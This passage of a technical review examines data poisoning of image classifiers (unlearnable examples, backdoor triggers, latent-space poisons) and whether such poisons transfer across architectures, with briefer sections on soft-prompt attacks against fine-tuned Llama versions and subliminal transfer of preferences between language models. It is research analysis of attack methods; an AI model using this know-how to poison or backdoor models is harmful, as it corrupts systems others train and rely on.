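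The paper's image-quality figures suggest larger changes. The signal-to-noise ratio reported for ImageNet is 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 6 out of 255. If no change exceeded 4, the ratio would be at least 36 decibels. The changes may be larger because the calibration changed only 50 of the numbers, whereas the attack on the code can change all of them. But the quality figures may be unreliable, because by the same measure all three pixel methods exceed their own limit of 8.

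In a study with 56 photographers, artists and content creators, DiffUE's pictures scored 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for the originals and between 2.91 and 3.76 for the pixel methods.

An owner can also steer the change towards a visible edit. Meerza and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the semantic codes to detect an attribute such as a smile, and used its weights as a direction $z_M$. Adding $\gamma\,(1 - \cos(z_\delta, z_M))$ to the loss favours changes in that direction. A network trained on celebrity faces edited towards curly hair reached 51.8 percent accuracy, close to guessing between two classes.

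### Accuracy after training on the altered pictures

Meerza and colleagues altered every picture in the training set and trained a ResNet-18. They also tried adversarial training, a common countermeasure in which the victim slightly changes each training picture to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the result. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images. The adversarial changes are at most 4 out of 255, and the ImageNet subset has 100 classes.

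| Dataset and training | Clean data | Error-minimising pixel noise | DiffUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.64 | 11.98 | 10.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.92 | 76.95 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 85.32 | 1.76 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 72.19 | 64.59 | 4.92 |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 82.54 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial | 70.23 | 67.86 | 17.20 |

With ordinary training, editing the semantic code has no real advantage over pixel noise. Both reduce accuracy to near chance, and pixel noise does slightly better on two of the three datasets. But DiffUE holds up better than pixel noise against defenses such as filters and purification, although one purification method raised accuracy to 34 percent.

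It isn't clear how far DiffUE's resistance to adversarial training extends. On CIFAR-10, pixel noise still held accuracy to 21 percent when the adversarial changes were at most 2 out of 255, but it failed almost completely at 4. DiffUE may fail similarly at a higher level. Meerza and colleagues tested only up to 4, so a test at 8, a common setting for adversarial training, would be useful.

"Semantic" describes the code that the owner edits, and the edits themselves need not make sense as content. If they only made frogs look more like typical frogs, training on them should help a network recognise real frogs. Accuracy near guessing on clean images means the network instead learned something that predicts the label in the altered images but is missing or misleading in clean ones.

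Traces left by the decoder can't explain the main result, because every training picture passed through it and the traces don't distinguish one class from another. They could explain part of another experiment, in which Meerza and colleagues altered only the frogs. The trained network misclassified clean frogs as horses, dogs and cats but still recognised the other classes. This could have happened if the network had learned to identify frogs by the decoder's traces. The paper doesn't report a control in which the frogs pass through the autoencoder with their codes unchanged, which would show how much the traces matter.

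### What the architecture table measures

To test transfer across architectures, Meerza and colleagues made the images with ResNet-18 and trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on them. They report that DiffUE gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods in every case.

But the ResNet-18 figures in this comparison are identical to those from adversarial training at 4/255, for every method and on both CIFAR datasets. Even the accuracy on clean data is 86.92 percent, not the 95.64 percent of ordinary training. Unless the figures are there by mistake, the test measures resistance to adversarial training and transfer to another network together. The pixel methods do badly even on ResNet-18, before the architecture changes.

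It is fairer to compare how much of each method's effect is lost when the architecture changes. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each architecture loses compared with the same architecture trained on clean data. The second network appears to be ResNet-50. Robust error-minimising noise is pixel noise made to withstand adversarial training, and stable error-minimising noise is a later version that uses random disturbances for the same purpose.

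| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, second network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 10.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.3 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 4.7 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 40.1 | 35.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| DiffUE | 69.8 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 58.4 |

When the network changed, DiffUE lost 2.6 points of its effect on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on CIFAR-100. Stable noise lost 4.8 and 8.0, a similar loss overall. DiffUE kept 96 percent of its original effect on CIFAR-10 and 87 percent on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the 88 and 83 percent for stable noise. So DiffUE transfers between these two networks, but most of its lead over stable noise was already there on ResNet-18. Only robust noise lost much of its effect, and only on CIFAR-100.

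ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 belong to the same family, so this is also a mild test. Meerza and colleagues expect unlearnable examples to "become less effective" as "architectural disparity increases". Their illustration is confusing, because they write that ResNet-50 "retains higher performance" with these examples than VGG-16 does. If "performance" means the network's accuracy, the protection works worse on the more similar network, which contradicts their claim. They presumably mean that the protection performs better on ResNet-50.

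Maps of the image regions that each network relies on, made for one picture of a dog, show that networks trained on clean data used the dog's face. After training on DiffUE's pictures, all the architectures used similar regions away from the face, whereas with stable noise the regions differed more. This fits the idea that DiffUE gives different networks the same misleading feature, but the maps cover only one picture.

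### Hiding one picture inside another

With ordinary training, error-minimising pixel noise can transfer very well across architectures. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Meng, Yi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this by comparing the noise with its own method on five architectures.

The method hides a second picture inside each training picture. Stable Diffusion generates the hidden pictures from a caption and an outline chosen for each class. The captions differ as much as possible between classes, so the pictures in one class might hide desks while those in another hide something very different. A second network then blends the hidden picture into the training picture. It first separates both into coarse and fine detail, and puts most of the change in the fine detail, where people are less likely to notice it. Each pixel value changes by at most 8 out of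 255.

In the class-wise version, every training picture in a class contains the same hidden picture. In the sample-wise version, the hidden pictures in a class have the same shape but different textures, which makes the method harder to discover.

The method gets its hidden pictures from a latent diffusion model, but it doesn't edit the latent code of the picture it protects. It isn't independent of architecture by construction either. While training the blending network, Meng and colleagues use a ResNet-18 to compare the changes within each class and make their features more similar. (They call these features "latent", but they belong to a classifier's feature space.)

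The accuracies after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Hidden pictures, class-wise | 10.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Hidden pictures, sample-wise | 12.9 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 65.7 |

Error-minimising noise reduced the accuracy of all five networks, including the transformer, to near chance, although it changes only pixels and depends on a surrogate model. It was less consistent on CIFAR-100, where DenseNet-121 still reached 65 percent accuracy and the other four stayed below 10 percent.

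The sample-wise version may have had almost no effect on the transformer. The comparison doesn't include the transformer's accuracy on clean data, but a different method that barely affected ResNet-18 left the transformer at 69 percent, so its normal accuracy may not be much higher than that. On CIFAR-100, however, the sample-wise version held the same architecture to 12.5 percent. The class-wise version changes the pictures in a similar way and worked on every network, so the consistency of the change within a class seems to matter more here than its semantic content.

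Semantic content didn't protect the poison from adversarial training either. With adversarial changes of up to 8 out of 255, ResNet-18 reached 82 to 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with both versions, compared with 84 percent on clean data. DiffUE was tested against a weaker countermeasure, so we can't conclude that it is more resistant.

### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to avoid dependence on any particular model. The Bayes error is the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes, because some inputs could belong to more than one class:

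$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1 - \max_c\, p(y = c \mid x)\Big]$$

It is a property of the data, so no architecture appears in the definition. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues look at each picture's neighbours. The estimated probability of class $c$ at picture $x_i$ is the share of that class among the other pictures, weighted by their similarity $s$ to $x_i$:

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} [y_j = c]\; s(x_j, x_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} s(x_j, x_i)}$$

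They then change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 so that the classes overlap more and the estimated error rises. They prove that the estimate can't fall if the steps are small enough, and conclude that the data become harder to learn "regardless of the training algorithm".

The proof doesn't show that the poisoned samples work on every network architecture, because for images the method measures similarity in the feature space of one network, a ResNet-18. It uses features because pixel distances are a poor guide to whether two photographs are similar. The classes overlap more in that space, where the estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.7 to 24.5 percent. But people can still recognise the altered pictures, so a good enough classifier could too, and the true Bayes error can't have risen nearly that much.

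The Bayes error also measures mistakes on the altered images, while the victim model is tested on clean ones. A Bayes error of 24.5 percent would still allow an accuracy of about 75 percent, but the trained ResNet-18 reached only 28 percent, so something other than the quantity in the theorem must cause much of the drop in accuracy.

The measured transfer is nevertheless good. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent:

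| Victim | Clean data | Altered data | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 28.1 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 95.1 | 29.9 | 65.3 |
| VGG-19 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.1 | 25.9 | 69.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.3 | 30.5 | 62.8 |

VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 lost more accuracy than ResNet-18, the surrogate network used to make the pictures. Protection therefore wasn't weaker here on networks that differed more from the surrogate, although Meerza and colleagues expect it to be for DiffUE. The method changes only pixels, so an owner can get fairly even results on different convolutional networks without a generative model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a transformer.

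They tested altering only part of the data, which is the more likely situation for someone whose pictures end up in a large scraped collection. A network trained on just the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2 percent accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised this to 92.5 percent, so the pictures meant to be unlearnable helped slightly. Adding the other half with the Bayes-error changes lowered it to 69.7 percent.

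Adversarial training raised accuracy on fully altered data back to 74.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5 points below the accuracy from training on the original pictures, but adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, to 84 percent in Meng and colleagues' tests. The protection may therefore account for only about half of the gap.

### One network that makes noise for any picture

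The methods so far optimise the changes for a given set of pictures, except for Meng and colleagues' blending network, which they trained once and reused. *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (Li, Cai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes another reusable network, which outputs pixel noise for any picture in a single pass. The "generator" in the title is this noise network, not one that turns latent codes into images.

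The network learns to produce noise that lowers a surrogate classifier's loss, as with ordinary error-minimising noise. The surrogate also sees versions of the pictures altered to look as if they came from a different dataset, which should keep the noise from depending too closely on the original one. A further term ties the noise to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PLC} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(S_{i,k})}$$

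Here $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $K$ is the number of classes, and $S_{i,k}$ measures how well the noise for image $i$ matches a numerical code for label $k$. The loss is low when the noise matches the correct label's code much better than the other codes, whatever the image shows.

Li and colleagues tested the noise on data like the training data, the same classes in another visual style, new classes, images of a different resolution, and other architectures. According to their presentation, accuracy fell to chance on data like the training data and on new classes, and the protection persisted on other architectures. The noise network is trained with a surrogate model's gradients, so they are claiming that the protection transfers across architectures, not that the method is independent of architecture by design.

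## Why the same samples might affect different networks

Poisons made in very different ways, by editing latent codes or plain pixels, have kept at least part of their effect on unfamiliar architectures. The argument that latent poisons should work on any architecture goes roughly as follows:

- The attacker decodes the changed code before releasing the sample, so every victim receives the same image.
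- Networks trained on similar data learn similar maps from images to labels.
- The image should therefore act on all of them alike.

The conclusion also requires that networks with similar maps change in similar ways when they train on the same new sample. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

### Every victim receives the same image

The victim trains on ordinary image files and has no contact with the generator $G$ or the latent code $z$, so a change $\delta$ to the code reaches the victim only as a change in the image, $G(z+\delta) - G(z)$.

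Training different networks on the same poisoned image can't be enough to make the poison work on all of them. An attacker makes a feature-collision poison by changing pixels directly to fit one classifier's activations. Like a poison made in a latent space, it is an ordinary image file, but it often does nothing to other architectures.

The networks may not receive identical pixels, because training code resizes, crops and flips pictures first. Developers may choose these steps to suit the architecture, and the choice can matter a lot. For example, flips and crops were enough to disable a trigger placed in one corner of the picture.

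### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, contains a proof relevant to the claim about similar maps. They were studying attacks on finished models and wanted to explain why text that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety training often works on another, while images optimised for the same purpose had mostly failed to transfer between models that accept both text and images.

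The proof uses a network with a single output score. It turns the input $x$ into a list of $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and combines them using the weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network has different activations and different weights:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x) \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

$Q$ can be any invertible matrix, so it may rotate, stretch or mix the activations. The two differences cancel out:

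$$\tilde{f}(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = f(x)$$

This holds for every possible input. An altered image is just another input, so it has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Suppose the attacker instead adds $\delta$ directly to the activations. The first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$, which means the two sets of activations line up in the direction that affects the score.

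Altering an image can affect two networks even when the same change to their activations would affect only one. Suppose an image produces the activations $(2, 1)$ in network A, which uses the first activation, 2, as its score. Network B produces the same numbers in the opposite order, $(1, 2)$, and uses the second, so its score is also 2. Subtracting 3 from the first activation lowers A's score to $-1$, but in B it gives $(-2, 2)$ and leaves the score at 2. If the attacker instead alters the image so that A's activations become $(-1, 1)$, B's become $(1, -1)$, and both scores fall to $-1$.

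For wider networks, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The most harmful change of a given size points along $w$, and the share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. An angle of 60 degrees preserves half of the effect, and 90 degrees preserves none, as in the example with the swapped activations. Beyond 90 degrees, the change pushes the score the wrong way.

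In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so they average $1/H$ and the coordinates are typically small. The average size of $R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 512 activations, the width of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, this comes to 0.035. On average, a change to the activations keeps about 3.5 percent of its effect, and half of the time that effect goes in the wrong direction.

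By the paper's formula, the average effect halves when the number of activations quadruples. This is slower than the exponential decline the paper reports for the size of the harm. The chance of a large effect does fall exponentially with the number of activations. With 512 activations, the chance that a fifth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below 1 in 13,000.

### Ten networks with different random seeds

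To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95 percent accuracy. The networks differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single change that would move them all into another class. They tuned the change on one, three, five or seven networks and tested it on others.

Changes to the pixels worked about as well or slightly less well on the new networks, but changes to the hidden activations mostly failed. Larger changes had a stronger effect only on the networks used for tuning, and tuning on more networks didn't help. Changes to the earliest layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' activations haven't diverged much by then.

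This experiment shows that a different random start can be enough to break an attack on activations, even when the architecture stays the same. Such an attack may therefore be even narrower than architecture-specific. The experiment didn't test transfer across architectures, because all ten networks shared one.

Networks with similar activations are an exception. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 language model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and kept 13 closely related versions. They attacked one version with a soft prompt, a series of 80 vectors fed directly into the model in place of words, and the same prompt consistently worked on other versions. The activations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Similarly, poisoned samples may work on an image classifier built on the same feature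 extractor as the attacker's surrogate.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter for poisons

The failed attacks aren't evidence against latent poisons, because they changed the victim network's activations, which Gupta and colleagues also call "latent". A decoded latent poison is an altered input, and that kind of change transfers perfectly in the proof.

The proof doesn't establish that latent poisons are independent of architecture either. It assumes that two networks give the same output for every possible input. Real networks mostly give the same outputs for ordinary photographs but can respond quite differently to altered ones, including unusual pictures produced by latent edits.

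A more serious problem is that the networks in the proof have finished training. Poisoning works by changing what a network learns, and two networks that compute the same function can learn different things from the same sample.

Suppose again that there are only two activations. In network A, a poisoned image has the activations $(1, 1)$ and the image the attacker wants to affect has $(2, -1)$. Network B computes the same activations, except that the second is three times as large and has a third of the weight, so its scores for every image match network A's.

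Now let both networks train only their last layer, for one step of gradient descent on the poisoned image. Each adds a multiple $c$ of that image's activations to its weights. Because the networks give the same score, they make the same error, and $c$ is the same for both. The score of the attacker's chosen image then changes as follows:

$$\text{A: } \ c\,[1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1)] = c \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \ c\,[1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot (-3)] = -7c$$

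Before this training step, networks A and B gave the same output for every input. If the poison raises the score in A, it lowers the score in B by seven times as much.

A pure rotation of the activations would have made no difference here, because it leaves the product of the two lists unchanged. A random rotation therefore does not affect this simple kind of poisoning, although it ruins an attack on activations. A stretch can reverse the poison's effect even when it has no effect on altered test images.

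### How similarly real networks learn from the same data

Some evidence on how much real networks differ in what they learn favours the argument for independence. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained small and large language models on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that were good or bad for a model with 760 million parameters were mostly also good or bad for one with 57 million, which used 175 times less computing power. The smallest model, which used 370 times less, had losses that matched the large model's pattern poorly on two of the six test sets.

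They also tested image classifiers, using small ResNets to estimate how much each training image helps or hurts the prediction for a given test image. They then checked how well these estimates predicted the losses of a large ResNet trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.21 with estimates from the large network itself and 0.19 with estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller.

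The same data can therefore influence networks of very different sizes in similar ways. But the image classifiers were all ResNets, so the comparison tested size and not architecture. Both correlations are also low, partly because the estimates are imperfect and training is random, so the data's influence could still differ greatly between networks. The training images were also ordinary ones that had not been tuned to a particular network.

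*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a language model with about a billion parameters to rank training examples by influence, then rewrites the examples at either end of the ranking. The same ranking was also useful for much larger models and for other model families. For these models, the effect of the rewriting was sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than with the model's own ranking, and the paper does not explain why.

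The evidence for transfer between networks is weaker when one model produces the data for another. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" language model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained "student" models on those numbers. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small language models, and the last compares Pythia with another family, OLMo.

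| Student and teacher | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference sometimes transfers between architectures. Students beat every control in 774 runs with a different architecture, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 229 such runs. But most of the effect disappears even when the architecture stays the same. The preference transfers about as poorly between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data orders as between a Pythia and an OLMo.

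If image poisons behave similarly, a sample that fails on a new architecture may fail partly because the network is new, whatever its design. A fair test would then also need to try the sample on a newly trained network with the same architecture as the surrogate.

Tang and colleagues also found signs that the two families learn the preference from different features of the data. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept how often each number occurred but had no other pattern. These retained 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia and only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. But the OLMo models were larger, and the researchers tested them with only one animal.

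In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) provide something close to a direct counterexample for images, in which two networks from the same family learned similar maps on clean data but didn't learn the backdoor equally well. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, with a patterned trigger and false labels on 5 percent of the training pictures. After ten passes through the data, the networks were 96 and 98 percent accurate on clean pictures, so they must have agreed on at least 93 percent of them. Yet the trigger worked on 42 percent of test pictures for ResNet-18 and 72 percent for ResNet-50. With 15 percent of the data poisoned, the gap was smaller, and the trigger worked on 88 and 94 percent.

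### When poisoning transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a more general account, which applies to both test-time attacks and poisoning. It is easiest to start with a finished victim model. Let $\nabla\ell$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and $\nabla\hat{\ell}$ the same gradient for the surrogate. The attacker moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The victim's loss then rises by about

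$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, S\, R \qquad S = \|\nabla \ell\| \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}$$

$S$ measures how vulnerable the victim is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is 1, the surrogate is as good as the victim itself, and if it is 0, the attack does nothing. (It plays the same role as the $R$ in the proof by Gupta and colleagues, but compares gradients with respect to the input.)

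They add a measure of how unstable the surrogate is, which depends on its complexity:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{\ell}\,\big]^2$$

The surrogate's loss on a given sample can vary across training sets $\mathcal{D}$ drawn from the same source. If this variance is high, the attacker may be exploiting something specific to one training run.

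For poisoning, the relevant loss is the victim's loss $L$ on clean pictures after training. A change to the poisoned sample $x_p$ can affect it only through the trained weights $w^*$:

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

The first factor describes how the trained weights respond to the sample. $S$ then measures how strongly small changes to the sample can alter the victim's training, and $R$ measures whether the same change pushes the surrogate and the victim in the same harmful direction. The argument for independence holds only if $R$ is close to 1 and $S$ is about equal for all architectures. Networks that map images to labels in similar ways do not necessarily meet either condition.

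### Experiments on small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested this explanation by poisoning classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They added up to 125 poisoned images to 500 clean training images to raise the error on all clean images. The surrogates were simple models such as logistic regression and support vector machines. Each had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model simple. The victims also included neural networks and random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

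Among models of the same type, the weakly regularised ones were more vulnerable, as the account predicts. The more closely the surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as an attack made with full access to the victim. In a few cases it did more, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the attacker avoid weak solutions.

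For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the victim, whereas for attacks on finished models, simple surrogates transferred best on average. The surrogate's variability mattered less for poisoning, and for support vector machines, higher variability was even associated with better transfer. A second experiment, with photographs of faces, gave mostly the same results, except that simple and complex surrogates transferred about equally well.

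Random forests resisted the transferred poisons fairly well, and so did neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. The researchers suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd samples without changing how they classify everything else. This flexibility may not protect them from backdoors, which only require the network to learn the odd samples and their trigger. In the experiment by Cinà and colleagues, the larger network was more vulnerable.

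None of the surrogates was a neural network, and at the time nobody had an efficient way to compute this kind of poison for neural networks. The account is therefore better supported for small classifiers than for the image networks that latent poisons target.

Xu and colleagues measure how vulnerable a picture is by its poisoning distance, which they define as the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean network give the picture the attacker's label. Pictures with larger distances were generally harder to attack. The distance depends on the network's weights, so a picture that is easy to attack in one architecture may be hard to attack in another.

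### What this predicts for latent poisons

If the attacker changes the latent code of the poisoned sample, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the code as

$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_p} L$$

The matrix $J$, which describes how the pixels change with the latent code, is the same for every victim, but $\nabla_{x_p} L$ still depends on the victim. Working in latent space changes which directions the attacker can move in, so gradients could align better or worse across networks than they do in pixel space, depending on what the generator filters out.

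InvLBA and DiffUE also use a surrogate network, which has a particular architecture. The decoder outputs an ordinary picture, but the surrogate still influences which picture it outputs.

The effect depends on the product of $S$ and $R$, so a victim that is poorly aligned with the surrogate may still be affected more if it is easier to poison. The effect therefore doesn't have to weaken steadily as the victim becomes less similar to the surrogate. This could explain why the latent trigger of Xiang and colleagues did better, on average, on a vision transformer than on MobileNetV2, which is more closely related to the surrogate. They report neither $S$ nor $R$, so this is only a possible explanation.

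One way to separate the two is to keep the victim fixed and change the surrogate, which leaves $S$ the same. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) includes such a test on CIFAR-10, with ResNet18, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 as surrogates and two optimisers. Attack success changed by at most 3.28 percent, and by less than 1 percent in 18 of 25 settings, so the surrogate's architecture hardly mattered for that attack. All three surrogates are convolutional networks, so the test doesn't cover the larger step to a transformer.

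*IU* (2026) tested a backdoor trigger made with a convolutional network. The trigger transferred well to other convolutional networks but only partly to a vision transformer, where it succeeded 75.4 percent of the time with 0.62 percent of the data poisoned. The paper attributes the drop to differences in how the two types of network represent features. The drop could also mean that the transformer learns this kind of trigger less readily, since the test changed the victim network and not the surrogate.

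The same reasoning applies to GAN blends, although they involve no surrogate. A fixed change $\delta$ to the poisoned picture alters each victim's loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_{x_p} L$, and that gradient differs between victims. I therefore expect uneven effects too, but without a bias towards a surrogate's architecture. The formula is only reliable for small changes, and moving a picture of a frog a fifth of the way towards a horse may be too large a change.

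The account also predicts that the same poisoned samples can affect networks with the same architecture differently. Cinà and colleagues found settings, generally with stronger regularisation, in which simple classifiers were accurate on clean pictures but hardly learned the backdoor. When they trained the ResNet-18 for 50 passes through the data instead of ten, with the same share of poisoned pictures, the trigger's success rate rose from 42 to 53 percent.

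## Whether the latent space is what makes samples transfer

Samples made in a latent space can work on unfamiliar architectures, but the latent space may not be the reason. To test this fairly, researchers would make two sets of samples with the same objective, one by changing pixels and one through a generator, and then train the same unfamiliar networks on each set. DiffUE comes close because it uses the same objective as error-minimising pixel noise, but its test across architectures apparently also involved adversarial training. Dataset distillation, where researchers optimise training images to help networks learn, provides cleaner tests.

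### One objective, with and without a generator

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images. Ideally, a network trained on them does almost as well as one trained on all the real data. As in poisoning, researchers optimise the images using a surrogate network, and the images often work badly on other architectures. One distillation method minimises the same expression as Witches' Brew, to align the gradient from the synthetic images with the gradient from the real ones.

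Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior*, introduced GLaD, which optimises codes instead of pixels. If $T$ is the real data and $\mathcal{L}$ the distillation loss, the two versions are

$$\min_x \ \mathcal{L}(x, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_z \ \mathcal{L}(G(z), T)$$

The researchers kept the generator's weights fixed and the other settings the same in both versions. Using a small convolutional network as the surrogate, they reduced ten-class subsets of ImageNet to one image per class. They then trained an AlexNet, a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on each set of ten images.

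One of the three losses they tried, trajectory matching, compares the effects of training on synthetic and real images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|w_{syn} - w_{real}\|^2}{\|w_{start} - w_{real}\|^2}$$

The weights $w_{start}$ come from a network partway through training on the real data, and $w_{real}$ are its weights after two more passes through that data. A copy of the network starts from $w_{start}$ and takes ten training steps on the synthetic images, which gives $w_{syn}$. The loss is low if $w_{syn}$ is close to $w_{real}$.

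With this loss, GLaD raised average accuracy on the four unfamiliar architectures from 33.4 to 39.9 percent on the ImageNet-A subset. Accuracy on the surrogate's own architecture fell slightly, from 51.7 to 50.7 percent, so the generator made the training images less dependent on the surrogate, not just better overall. With the other two losses, accuracy rose by 3.1 and 4.4 points on the unfamiliar architectures, but it also rose by 0.9 and 1.6 points on the surrogate's, so some of that gain is unrelated to transfer.

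Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the pixel version's poor transfer to fine, high-frequency patterns. When every pixel can change freely, the optimiser finds patterns that strongly affect the surrogate but have little useful effect on another network. A generator can't easily produce such patterns, so the optimiser must reduce the loss another way.

Optimising activations inside the generator worked better than optimising its usual latent codes. The generator, StyleGAN-XL, builds up a picture layer by layer, and GLaD can optimise the activations at any layer along with the inputs to all later ones. Early layers gave realistic pictures from which the networks learned too little, while late layers allowed more overfitting to the surrogate. The twelfth layer worked best for trajectory matching, and later layers for the other two losses. The researchers chose these layers by accuracy on unfamiliar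 architectures, which may inflate GLaD's accuracy on the subsets used for the choice, but average accuracy also rose on the other subsets. *Hierarchical Features Matter* (2024) criticises the use of one fixed layer, because the best layer differs between datasets.

### Untrained generators helped about as much

GLaD also worked with generators that had not been trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, which used gradient matching on larger images, Cazenavette and colleagues replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained on Pokémon, one trained on human faces, and one with random weights. The table shows average accuracy on unfamiliar architectures, in percent, for five ImageNet subsets.

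| How they made the images | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 38.3 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet generator | 37.4 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 34.4 |
| Untrained generator | 39.3 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 34.5 |
| Pokémon generator | 39.1 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| Face generator | 38.3 | 40.2 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 34.0 |

All four generators improved the mean by about five points, and the untrained one did as well as the one trained on ImageNet. On subset A, none of them clearly helped.

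This is strong evidence that the generator works mainly as a filter. An untrained generator has not learned what a bird looks like, but its layers still restrict the patterns that the optimiser can easily produce. The result shows only that the generator doesn't have to supply meaningful content. Such content may still transfer well, since the distillation loss draws it from real photographs in every row.

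On CIFAR-10, training the generator made a small difference. With trajectory matching, average accuracy was 24.1 percent for pixels, 27.1 percent for an untrained generator and 28.0 percent for a trained one. The untrained generator helped some architectures much more than others, adding 6.7 points on ResNet18 but only 0.7 on the vision transformer.

These results are only indirect evidence about poisons, because a clean-label poison has to look like an ordinary photograph and a distilled image does not. A direct test would be to make Witches' Brew poisons with and without an untrained generator, keeping the visible changes equally small, and compare how well they transfer.

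### Newer filters, including one without a generator

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, improved transfer without any generator. They store each image as a pyramid of layers $P_r$, from a single pixel up to 256 by 256 pixels, then enlarge all the layers to full size and add them:

$$X = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{256}(P_r)\Big)$$

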